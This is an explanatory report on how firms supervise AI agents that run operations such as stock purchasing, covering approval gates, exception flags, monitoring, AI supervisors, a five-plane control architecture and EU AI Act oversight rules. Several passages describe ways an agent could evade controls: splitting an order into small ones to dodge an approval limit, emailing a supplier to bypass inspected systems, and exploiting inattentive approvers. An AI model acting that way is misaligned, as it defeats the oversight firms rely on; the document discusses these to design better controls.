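# How firms govern AI agents that run business operations, and how people can intervene without stopping the agents from learning

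## AI agents that run operations, and the ways people can step in

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions with tools, such as placing an order or sending a message. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write, plan and follow instructions. Firms use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers, and some retailers now use them to buy stock and negotiate with suppliers. Each of these uses needs a supervision structure, which sets out who or what monitors the agent, who may stop it and who is responsible for the result. The structure has to prevent serious mistakes while still letting the agent and the firm learn from experience, and these two aims often conflict.

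*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that no definition of an agent is generally accepted. Singapore's government uses a loose definition, in which an agent plans and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, defines an agent more mechanically, as software that runs in a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. Software without that loop is not an agent under this definition, even if it calls a language model. The loop lets the system try another approach when the first one fails, and it also means that nobody has specified in advance exactly what the system will do.

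### From formulas to agents

Stock ordering shows the difference, because firms automated much of it long before language models. A traditional ordering program estimates demand from past sales, sets a target stock level and orders whatever is missing. The target depends on the profit from selling one item, *p*, and the cost of holding one item for one period, *h*. The stock should cover demand in a share *p*/(*p* + *h*) of periods. With *p* = 3 and *h* = 1, the program aims to have enough stock in three periods out of four. It applies the same rule even when something unusual happens, such as a competitor closing or a lorry going missing.

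Other software makes recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. GrubMarket's tool for food distributors drafts purchase orders from supplier documents, and staff can review each draft before creating the order, according to EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors’ Purchase Orders* (2026). By contrast, software from the startup Atomic now automates 90% of purchasing at DashMart, a chain of stores owned by the delivery company DoorDash, and employees handle the exceptions it flags, according to PYMNTS's *DoorDash Hands 90% of DashMart Purchasing to AI* (2026).

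A firm can give an agent more tools without loosening its supervision, or loosen its supervision without giving it more tools. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as how far a system is designed to run without its user's involvement. It distinguishes this from agency, which grows with the tools the system can use. For example, a purchasing agent that can email suppliers, change prices and move money, but must ask before each step, has a lot of agency and little autonomy.

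Whether an AI system recommends actions or carries them out can affect results as well as workload. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom played an ordering game built on real sales data. A standard formula alone scored 0.376 on a profit scale. A language model that saw the formula's output and could depart from it scored 0.482. When a person read the model's recommendation and then placed the order, the score rose to 0.534. When the model placed the orders and the person could only offer guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model alone. Unlike the formula, the model could detect a shift in demand or a shipment that had never arrived, but it sometimes mistook random noise for a trend. People helped most when the model misread the situation, for example by missing a lost shipment.

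Those players handled one product at a time, while a purchasing department handles many. The best-scoring arrangement also needs a person involved in every order.

### A thousand orders a day

Suppose a retailer's agent places 1,000 purchase orders a day. A planner needs perhaps four minutes to check an order properly, looking at recent sales, stock, price and delivery date. Checking every order would take about 67 hours a day, slightly more than eight people could do in eight-hour shifts, so the retailer would have saved little by buying the agent.

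Suppose one of the thousand is an order for 900 cases of ice cream, for a warehouse that normally sells 200 a week. The previous week was very hot, and the agent treated the jump in sales as a lasting trend.

A person can step in before this order goes out, while it is going out, or after its results are in. In the first case, the order waits at an approval gate until somebody agrees to it. The retailer loses no money on the ice cream, but someone has to take the four minutes to check each order, including the ones that were fine. In the second, a planner watches orders as they go out and can halt one before the supplier ships it, but only by looking at the right line at the right time. In the third, the freezers are already full when someone reviews the order, but the review can still change what happens after the next hot week.

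Most firms with this volume would end up with some form of supervision by exception, in which the agent acts on routine cases and a person sees only the flagged ones. If the retailer's software flagged one order in ten, roughly the share left over at DashMart, planners would have 100 orders to check, which one person could do in about six hours and 40 minutes. But planners would catch a bad order only if the software flagged it. The software will probably flag an order for 900 cases of ice cream but miss one for 260 cases placed for the same bad reason.

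An agent can also escalate a case, which means handing it to a person instead of deciding it. Duvo.ai, a European company, sells retailers an agent that answers suppliers' price proposals. Its chief executive told Modern Retail, in *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), that the agent passes the conversation to the retailer when a supplier becomes angry or turns down too many offers. A co-founder of Gain, which sells similar negotiating agents, told the same outlet that customers should keep a person involved until they trust the system, and then decide how often to check in. Both men have a commercial interest in these agents, and neither gave figures on how often the handover comes in time.

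Salgado-Criado (2025) argues in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that oversight belongs in ordinary operations at every level of risk, because any automated decision process has flaws and gets worse over time, and because a firm has business goals to protect as well as legal duties. The retailer in the ice cream example wants to know about such flaws even though nobody's rights are at stake.

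How the planner intervenes in the order matters as much as when. The four kinds of intervention have different lasting effects.

- A **stop** halts the action without saying what would have been right. The planner rejects the order and the 900 cases stay with the supplier. The agent's records now contain a refusal, which could have been about the quantity, the price, the supplier or the delivery date.
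- An **override** replaces the agent's decision with the person's own. The planner changes 900 to 200 and sends the order. The warehouse gets a sensible delivery, and the records contain a better number but no reason for it.
- A **correction** gives the agent information meant to change what it does later. The planner tells it that the sales came from a heatwave that has ended, and that after a hot spell it should order from the seasonal average.
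- A **rule change** alters the goals, limits or procedures behind all later decisions. The head of purchasing decides that any order above three times the four-week average must wait for approval, or that the agent must consult a weather forecast before it buys frozen goods.

A planner in a hurry may do only the first or second of these, since either deals with today's problem, though neither helps much with the next heatwave.

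### Where the learning happens

An agent or a firm learns when experience changes its later behaviour. This can happen in three places, and much confusion about whether agents "learn on the job" comes from mixing them up.

One is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Changing them is expensive because the firm needs computing equipment and has to test the model for safety again. It also risks erasing abilities the model already had. *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives cost and complexity as the reason most agents built on language models are deployed with their weights frozen. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 70% of teams with deployed agents wrote instructions for off-the-shelf models and did not adjust the weights. Research is also moving towards combining changes to the weights with stored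 experience. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that further training can improve the way an agent uses experience it has stored.

If a retailer rents its model, the weights change mainly when the supplier releases a new version. These releases have little to do with the retailer's own experience, and they can cause problems. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept using an old model because newer ones broke workflows built around the old one's behavior.

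Agents usually store lessons in a second place, their notes and instructions. After a task, the system writes down a lesson in plain language and looks it up when a similar case arises. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, lists stored memories and growing libraries of skills among the ways an agent can keep improving while its weights stay fixed. The planner's remark about heatwaves would be stored here, as a note on what to do when a hot week has just ended.

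In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) show how much the content of such feedback can matter. They ran agents with frozen weights through 97 simulated banking requests, four times each. The baseline agent could search some 700 policy documents but kept nothing from one attempt to the next. A second version learned after each attempt only whether it was right or wrong, and wrote its own lesson from that; after a failure, it could record only what to avoid. A third version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. With the open model Mistral Large, the second version's success rate was 1.6 times the baseline, and the third version's was 2.6 times. The third version solved 22 of the 84 requests that the baseline never solved.

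The experiment may overstate these gains. Requests were repeated, so part of the improvement comes from the agent remembering answers to questions it had already seen. The feedback was always accurate, unlike a busy planner's, and the experimenters work for the company that makes the memory system. The ranking of the results is more credible than the multiples. In the ice cream example, it suggests that a planner who types one sentence of explanation gives the agent much more information than one who clicks "reject". That click gives the agent even less than the experiment's one-bit verdict, because the verdict described something that had happened.

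The third place where knowledge can build up is the firm itself, in its rules and in what its staff know. A planner who has dealt with ten of these orders knows how a heatwave affects the agent. A purchasing head who has read the month's review changes the approval limit. A firm can get better at using an agent every quarter even if the agent's weights and notes never change, and it keeps that knowledge when it changes supplier. Stored notes may also remain useful after a change of supplier. Tablan and colleagues let each of their two models read the notes that the other had built up, and both did better than they had with none.

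### Too much intervention and too little

Every intervention that prevents a loss also removes some evidence. If the planner stops the ice cream order, nobody will find out whether the 900 cases would have sold, as they might have if the heat had come back. Researchers call this gap censored feedback, and it grows as firms become more cautious. A retailer that stops every unusually large order will build up a record in which large orders look like mistakes, because the ones that would have sold never went through.

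Even a correct intervention can make an agent worse if the agent applies the lesson too widely. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes this risk in agents that repair software, where a shared memory can carry a rule learned from one type of error into the instructions for unrelated errors. Similarly, even if the planner was right about the ice cream, the purchasing agent could apply the note about hot weather to sun cream and start cutting those orders in June.

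A firm that steps back to avoid all this faces other problems. Agents work at machine speed, and Reid and colleagues point out that a failure can pass through a system before anyone has time to react. The problem is worse when a firm runs many copies of one agent. If 40 warehouses each use a copy, all 40 copies will very likely misread a hot week in the same way on the same morning, which 40 human buyers would not do.

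Stepping back also harms the staff, though more slowly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they think human operators are unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators must still watch the machine and take over when it fails, but they no longer do the routine work that used to prepare people for this.

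Taking over is difficult, partly because skills fade without use. An operator who was once expert at steadying a process by hand may overcorrect like a beginner after months of monitoring. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they understand a process mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called over by an alarm has had no such time. The takeover also comes when something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

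Watching is no easier. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, Bainbridge argued that if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can judge only in a general way whether those decisions are acceptable.

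Not all of this applies to a purchasing department, because planners don't have to stabilize a reactor in seconds and an order can usually wait an hour. Bainbridge advised that the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and inexpensive, and holding back one doubtful order is both. Frequent alarms also give operators practice, so a planner who handles 100 flagged orders a day will stay in practice, unlike a night-shift operator in a quiet plant. But that planner no longer sees ordinary orders. After two years of seeing only new products, failed suppliers and strange quantities, the planner will find it hard to say what a normal week of ice cream orders looks like, and a new colleague who has never placed a routine order will find it even harder. Bainbridge was particularly worried about such successors, because the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people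 who had once run them by hand, and the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

The proposed remedies were training on simulators, teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses, and having the operator run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. For the retailer, the last remedy might mean that planners spend 80 minutes a day placing 20 ordinary orders themselves. That time is hard to justify in a budget when the agent has gone months without a serious mistake. Yet Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest spending on training the people who stand by.

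## Published designs for supervising agents

Engineers, consultants and academics have published many schemes for supervising AI agents. Most are proposals, and few include measurements of whether they reduce mistakes. A scheme that sounds sensible in outline can fail when someone traces a single purchase order through it.

### The role left to the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels by what the user still does. For a purchasing agent and the planner who uses it, they would look like this:

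1. Operator: the planner decides what to buy, and the agent helps on request, for example by looking up last summer's sales.
2. Collaborator: the planner and the agent share the work, and the planner can take over any part of it at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and places the orders and asks for the planner's views. The planner can pause it and comment, but may have no way to edit an order directly.
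4. Approver: the agent turns to the planner only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires sign-off.
5. Observer: the planner can read the activity log and switch the agent off, with nothing in between.

The planner has fewer ways to intervene as the agent's level of independence rises. At level 2, the planner can rewrite the ice cream order. At level 3, the planner can only explain what is wrong with it, at level 4 mostly answers yes or no, and at level 5 can only shut the agent off. An agent learns little from a refusal or a shutdown, so a firm that gives its agent more independence loses some chances to teach it.

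The essay treats an agent's level of autonomy as a choice for developers, separate from how capable the agent is. It proposes that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or environment change. To find that level, testers would first run the agent alone, then add help from a user step by step until it passed. Nobody has run this test yet. It also fits the essay's definition of autonomy poorly, because an agent that works unattended but does the job badly would get a low score even though it is highly autonomous under that definition.

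### Approval gates

In *Governing Agentic AI in Enterprise Operations*, Koumpan and Dimpi (2026), who both work for IBM, propose deciding which actions need a person's approval by how much money they involve, how legally sensitive they are and whether anyone can reverse them. Their example, which does not test the scheme, is a recruiting assistant that may schedule interviews alone but needs approval to extend a job offer.

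Suppose the 900 cases of ice cream cost €20 each, and the retailer holds every order above €10,000. The agent drafts the order, and the purchasing software calculates a total of €18,000 and holds the order. The planner checks recent sales and stock, then approves or refuses it. If the planner approves, the agent receives a permission that covers only this order and expires once the order has gone to the supplier.

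The planner who approved the order is accountable for it, provided the records show who that was. Koumpan and Dimpi warn that many firms let agents work under the login of whoever started them. The log then attributes an ice cream purchase to someone who never saw it. They want each agent to have its own identity, with a separate record that traces every action to a named person's authorisation.

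Approval can become rubber-stamping, which the Knight Institute essay lists as an open problem at level 4. The essay adds that an agent whose aims differ from its user's could exploit the user's inattention to get risky actions approved. One answer is to hold so few orders for approval that the planner can think about each. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, also suggests that staff decide what they would do before they look at the AI's proposal. A planner who would have ordered 200 cases will then notice if the AI proposes 900. Deciding first takes nearly as long as a proper check, so it works only if the retailer holds few orders. Neither source tests how carefully people review under these conditions.

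An agent can also get around a gate by splitting the order. Nine orders of 100 cases cost €2,000 each, and none reaches the limit. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, discusses the same problem with refunds, where an agent could replace one large refund with a series of small credits. Tallam's solution is to require approval whenever the agent pays out money, whatever tool it uses. That works for a customer service agent that rarely pays anyone, but a purchasing agent spends money with every order, so the rule would hold all 1,000 orders for approval. The retailer would do better to limit the running total, for example by requiring approval once one warehouse has ordered €10,000 of ice cream in a week.

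### Supervision by exception

Under supervision by exception, the agent places most orders without waiting for approval. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour in restocking, in which people set boundaries and supervise while the agent plans and places orders within them. A separate literature on decision rights covers how a firm should set those boundaries.

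The agent's smaller mistaken order from the earlier example, for 260 cases, passes the software's check because the quantity is below three times the four-week average, the firm knows the supplier and the price is normal. The order goes out within seconds and nobody reads it. Since no one approved it, responsibility falls on the head of purchasing, who set the limits. A firm should say so in advance, or the planners will be blamed for an order they never saw.

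The limits catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody anticipated. Random checks are the best remedy, and *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) includes them in a four-tier scheme. Cases in the "auto" and "spot check" tiers go through, while those in the "gate" and "hold" tiers stop for a person. Suppose planners check 18 of the 900 unflagged orders each day, which takes 72 minutes, and nine of the 900 are bad. The chance of finding at least one bad order is about 17% on any one day and about 97% over 20 working days. Spot checks will therefore rarely catch a particular bad order, but they will probably reveal within a month that the agent misreads hot weather. They also avoid censored feedback, because the order still goes through.

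Trumpler and colleagues are among the few who ran a test. They built an autonomy score from how much the user delegates to the agent, advises it and works alongside it. They then compared the score with costs in a simulated beer distribution game, in which each firm in a supply chain orders from the one above it. The score was only weakly linked to costs overall, but greater autonomy helped firms further up the chain and harmed those closer to the customer, such as retailers. A simulated game is weak evidence about real purchasing, but the result suggests that the right amount of autonomy depends on a firm's place in the chain.

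### Continuous monitoring with a power to stop

In this design, the agent acts without asking first, while a person monitors its work continuously and can halt, change or override a single output before it does harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this real-time oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*.

Tallam separates blocking an action from compensating for it afterwards, and points out that some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. If the agent sends the ice cream order at 7:02, and at 7:40 a planner sees on a dashboard that one warehouse has ordered four and a half times its usual amount, the supplier already has the order. The planner must stop the agent and also cancel the order before the lorry leaves. A retailer that relies on monitoring therefore needs suppliers who accept late cancellations.

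The planner on duty is responsible for catching the order, which may be unfair, since a thousand orders in an eight-hour day is one every 29 seconds. Bainbridge's point about the limits of human vigilance applies here, and Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do it. They recommend alerts that direct the planner's attention. These help, but they bring the arrangement close to supervision by exception, which depends on good flags in the same way.

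People may also hesitate to press the button because stopping a whole system is expensive and restarting it is awkward. Herrmann describes lorry drivers who switch off an automatic braking assistant near motorway entrances, where it brakes needlessly, and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann instead proposes a pause that ends automatically after a set time, when the system notifies the driver. The retailer's planner could pause the agent's buying of frozen goods for one warehouse until noon while it kept buying everything else.

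Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that firms should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. This emergency brake is one of seven rules for running models inside companies (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He also called for tamper-proof activity logs, independent audits and disclosure of security failures (Free Press Journal, *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'*). He said firms that deploy advanced AI should not simply rely on the model makers' assurances (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI*).

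If the model may be compromised, the mechanism for stopping the agent has to work from outside the model and without its cooperation, for instance by cancelling the agent's credentials. Nadella's argument is an opinion rather than a research finding, and his company sells both AI models and security software.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, sets out how the company's own models should behave. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around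 a rule. For example, a purchasing agent built on such a model should leave an order unplaced rather than split it into nine smaller orders to get around a rule.

Microsoft has not yet used its draft code of conduct for AI models in training, so nobody can say whether it works. The 37-page text should guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*.

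### An AI supervisor beneath a human one

A second AI system can read every order, which no planner can do. The Knight Institute essay allows for this by defining the user as a person or another AI. In Tallam's design, an agent can escalate to a human or to "a more-authorized agent". Anthropic tried an AI manager in Project Vend, its experiment with an AI-run shop.

Seck gives the most detailed design. The system breaks a decision into steps such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging the conclusion. A step called "govern" then reads the whole record and assigns one of the four tiers. It relies partly on measurements the software makes, such as the share of required sources that returned any data. The model's ratings of its own reasoning carry a weight of 40%.

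In the ice cream case, the purchasing agent drafts the order using data on sales, stock and promotions, but the weather forecast fails to load. The supervisor finds that only three of the four required sources returned data and sends the order to the gate, with a note about the missing forecast. The planner reduces the order from 900 to 200 and releases it. The planner is accountable for that order, but the firm has to name someone else to be accountable for the orders that the supervisor lets through, most sensibly whoever configured the supervisor.

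Two language models may share the same blind spot, however. Seck cites a study by Gu and colleagues of 3,600 medical cases, in which groups of AI agents sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer. In 24–38% of cases, the group suppressed a correct minority opinion. Seck's safeguards are the mechanical measurements and a rule that the supervisor can raise the review tier but never lower it. The rule gives limited protection because the starting tier is "auto", the lowest. If all four sources load and both models mistake the hot week for a trend, nothing raises the tier and the order goes out. A firm could fix this for frozen goods by starting them at "gate", but planners would have more work.

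Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to authorise treatment. It decided ten correctly, compared with six and five for two standard ways of prompting a language model. All the wrong decisions by those two methods went through without any alert to a person, whereas Seck's system sent its mistakes to the gate. The result is encouraging but weak, because eleven cases are very few, Seck built the system being tested, and neither of the other methods is designed to call in a person. Seck also mentions two wrong cases when describing the errors, which seems inconsistent with ten correct decisions out of eleven.

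### Permission as a condition of execution

Any of these structures can fail if the agent has a way around it. Suppose the retailer's software inspects every order in the purchasing system, but the agent emails a supplier to ask for 900 cases "as discussed". The supplier then ships an order that the software never inspected.

Seck calls the usual approach supervised execution, in which the firm lets the agent work and checks whether the output is acceptable. This can fail through any path the check does not cover. Under governed execution, the agent needs permission to act at all. It has no standing power to commit the firm's money. It gets that power for a single order once that order's conditions are met, and the order waits if the reviewer is away.

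Governed execution is safer for actions that a firm cannot reverse. But a fault in the gate does more harm than a fault in an inspection, because it also blocks good orders, which the inspection would have let through. Governed execution works only if either the supplier will not ship based on an email alone or the firm controls the agent's email as strictly as its purchasing account.

### The five-plane architecture

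Tallam's design tries to cover all such routes at once. It divides the machinery into five "planes". The reasoning plane makes the decision, taking into account the agent's plan, what it has already done in the session and whose authority it is using. Four more planes carry the decision out, mostly with equipment that large firms already have:

- The network plane controls which systems the agent can reach.
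- The identity plane issues short-lived credentials.
- The endpoint plane checks the machine on which the agent runs.
- The data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, fetches information, chooses a tool, fills in the details, sends the action, or receives the reply, and when the system seals the record. At each point it can let the agent continue or use one of six interventions. It can pause the agent, escalate to a higher authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back what the agent has done.

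For the ice cream order, the reasoning plane might accept the plan, restrict the agent to one warehouse's sales records and escalate when the agent enters 900. The planner changes the figure to 200. The identity plane issues a credential for that order, the network plane opens the connection to the supplier, and the order goes out. If any plane that must approve the order fails to respond, the order does not go out. Afterwards the firm has a single record of who delegated what, which rules applied and what each plane did.

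The design also limits the authority that passes from one agent to another. If the head of purchasing holds a set of powers *K*₀, a planning agent holds *K*₁ and an ordering agent holds *K*₂, the ordering agent can use only the powers in all three sets, *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ *K*₂. Suppose the head of purchasing can place orders, change prices and pay invoices, but gives the planning agent only the powers to place orders and change prices, and the planning agent passes on only the power to place orders. The ordering agent then cannot pay an invoice, even if a fraudulent supplier instructs it to by email.

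Tallam tested the rules engine, the software that makes the decisions. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, it always calculated the right set of powers, and a decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average. In tests that deleted one entry from the log, the basic version detected 88.2% of deletions, and a version that also certified the latest entry detected all of them. But Tallam simulated the agent and the four enforcement planes, so these results show only that the engine follows its rules quickly, not whether a firm would make fewer bad purchases or how many orders its planners would have to read.

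Tallam acknowledges that most agent software reliably allows outside intervention at only one of the seven points, when the action goes out, and that the architecture controls what an agent may do but not how well it judges. An order for 900 cases would pass every plane if it were within the agent's authority.

None of the six interventions corrects the agent. When the system modifies an action, the agent continues as if it had chosen the new version itself. It would treat 200 as its own figure and have nothing to learn from. The sealed record includes the change, so a firm could use such records to teach the agent, but it would have to build that step itself.

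### From a single intervention to a lasting change

Herrmann pays more attention to learning. In this scheme, an intervention changes the system's behaviour for one case or a limited time, and the system then resumes normal operation. Herrmann calls a permanent rule change a reconfiguration.

 

Herrmann's example is the knob on an office coffee machine. Turning it makes one stronger cup, and the next person still gets the usual coffee.

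Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they take, and illustrates them with warehouses, purchasing and delivery.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects or delays a decision | Delay one order until a storm has passed |
| 2 | Changes the decision in the current case | Enter the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes data, limits or rules for the current case | Enter a rule that certain goods no longer get priority delivery |
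| 4 | Changes a rule to see what happens | Have the route planner avoid a road, to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Changes a rule for certain future cases | Delay some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Changes several linked cases, watching for side effects | Hold an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

Level 4 is the most useful for a firm that wants to learn. Herrmann describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is about to fail. The operator keeps a spare ready and lets the pump run to find out whether the warning was right. A retailer could do the same with a disputed order by letting part of it through to a warehouse with spare freezer space. This costs a little money but gives the retailer evidence it would not get by refusing the order.

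Repeated interventions can also reveal a flaw in the agent's rules. If planners cut the ice cream order after every hot week, the firm should change the rules instead of relying on planners to keep catching the mistake. Herrmann therefore wants the system to record each intervention and staff to note their reasons. Managers also have to support staff who intervene, because many employees won't reject an AI's decision without the organisation's backing.

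Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions but did not test them. No complete system of this kind exists yet, and laboratory studies are difficult because interventions respond to rare events that experimenters cannot easily reproduce.

Gaube and colleagues address the same gap between noticing a problem and fixing its cause. They distinguish the oversight architecture from the oversight process. The architecture is a static description of the people, tools, tasks and organisation involved. In the process, people monitor the system, assess risks, decide, intervene and watch the results. The architecture has at least three layers. For the retailer, a planner would correct individual orders in real time, a technical team would look for patterns over weeks and adjust the agent, and a compliance officer would enforce laws and contracts.

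A firm's process can fail even when its architecture is complete. The retailer may have a planner who can stop the agent and a technical team that can change the agent's instructions. But if the planner has no way to tell the technical team that this is the third heatwave order this summer, the team will not change anything.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other, which is useful to know before an agent starts work. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, but they did not measure the likelihood or severity of harm.

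## What the law requires of human oversight

For most business operations, the law leaves the choice among these designs to the firm. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment or education. The list does not include buying ice cream or answering customers. The retailer could let its agent place all 1,000 daily orders with nobody watching and still comply with the Act's oversight rules.

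Annex III's list of high-risk uses includes AI that decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors workers' performance, or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that assigns shifts to warehouse packers. The agent is high-risk if it gives the busiest shifts to the fastest packers, but probably not if it assigns shifts based only on who is available that day.

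The intended purpose depends on how the seller describes the system in manuals, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless those materials consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk category that could bring in ordinary chatbots and agents. Arthur Cox, another law firm, points out that a firm could not avoid the category by adding a human reviewer, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for.

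An agent can also drift into a listed use that nobody chose. For example, the retailer might ask a general office agent why frozen deliveries are late, and the agent might start ranking packers by speed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act is poorly suited to this situation because its rules on who becomes responsible assume that somebody deliberately put the system to that use.

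### A power to stop, but no duty to approve

The European Union's oversight duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and selling one unit before that date also exempts later units of the same model. A company that sells shift-planning agents therefore has a reason to release one early and then avoid significant design changes, even if experience shows how to improve it.

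Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard, override or reverse its decisions. They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

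Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. If the shift agent makes 300 assignments a week, the warehouse supervisor may let all of them through. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for policing and border control. For other uses, supervision by exception can be enough if it suits the system's risks and level of autonomy.

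Of the four kinds of intervention, Article 14 requires a stop and an override but not a correction or a rule change. The retailer could comply even if a supervisor moved the same packer off the Saturday shift every week and no one ever told the agent why.

Article 26 covers the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. If the firm has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A retailer that keeps them for only six months will have deleted August's logs by the following summer, when it could have used them to check whether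 the agent was repeating last year's mistakes.

### Systems that go on learning

The Act allows high-risk systems to keep learning after release, but Article 15 requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes the data it later learns from. Suppose the shift agent gives busy shifts to packers with high speed figures, and packers can only achieve high figures on busy shifts. The agent's records will then keep supporting its initial ranking of packers. This resembles censored feedback, because nobody finds out how the other packers would have done on busy shifts. The provider could, for example, reduce the risk by assigning some busy shifts by rota.

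Article 43 requires the provider to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before release and again after any substantial modification. A change is substantial if the original assessment did not plan for it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Changes that result from learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and documented them. For example, the provider of the shift agent might specify that it will update its speed estimates weekly, within set limits. That plan would not cover the agent if it later began to take sickness absence into account.

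A new assessment may not be a heavy burden, because providers of staff management systems do it themselves, without an outside body. CERRE adds that under the EU's general product guidance, the provider need not repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

It is often unclear which changes are substantial. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants, then feeds it attendance data, adds video analysis and uses it to judge employees for promotion. This is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. It is less clear whether retraining the system on the past year's applications or adjusting the scoring weights in the seller's own settings would also count.

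CERRE lists revised instructions and new oversight arrangements among the changes that might alter a system's risks. These are two of the main ways a firm learns to use an agent. A firm that writes its lessons into the agent's instructions, or checks fewer decisions after a good year, might therefore need a new assessment unless the provider had planned for such changes. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidance on this, which CERRE wants to include examples of changes that do and do not count. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or advised CERRE's series, and they would benefit from clear and generous limits.

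A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and a ward alarm adjusts its sensitivity based on those scores. A planned update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm may now work less well because it relied on the old scores. Neither system has had a substantial modification. A retailer could have the same problem if its sales forecasts feed both its purchasing agent and its shift agent.

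### Decisions about individual people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018 and also covers systems that are not high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right belongs to individuals, so a packer could invoke it after an automated dismissal, but a supplier that is a company could not do so after losing an order.

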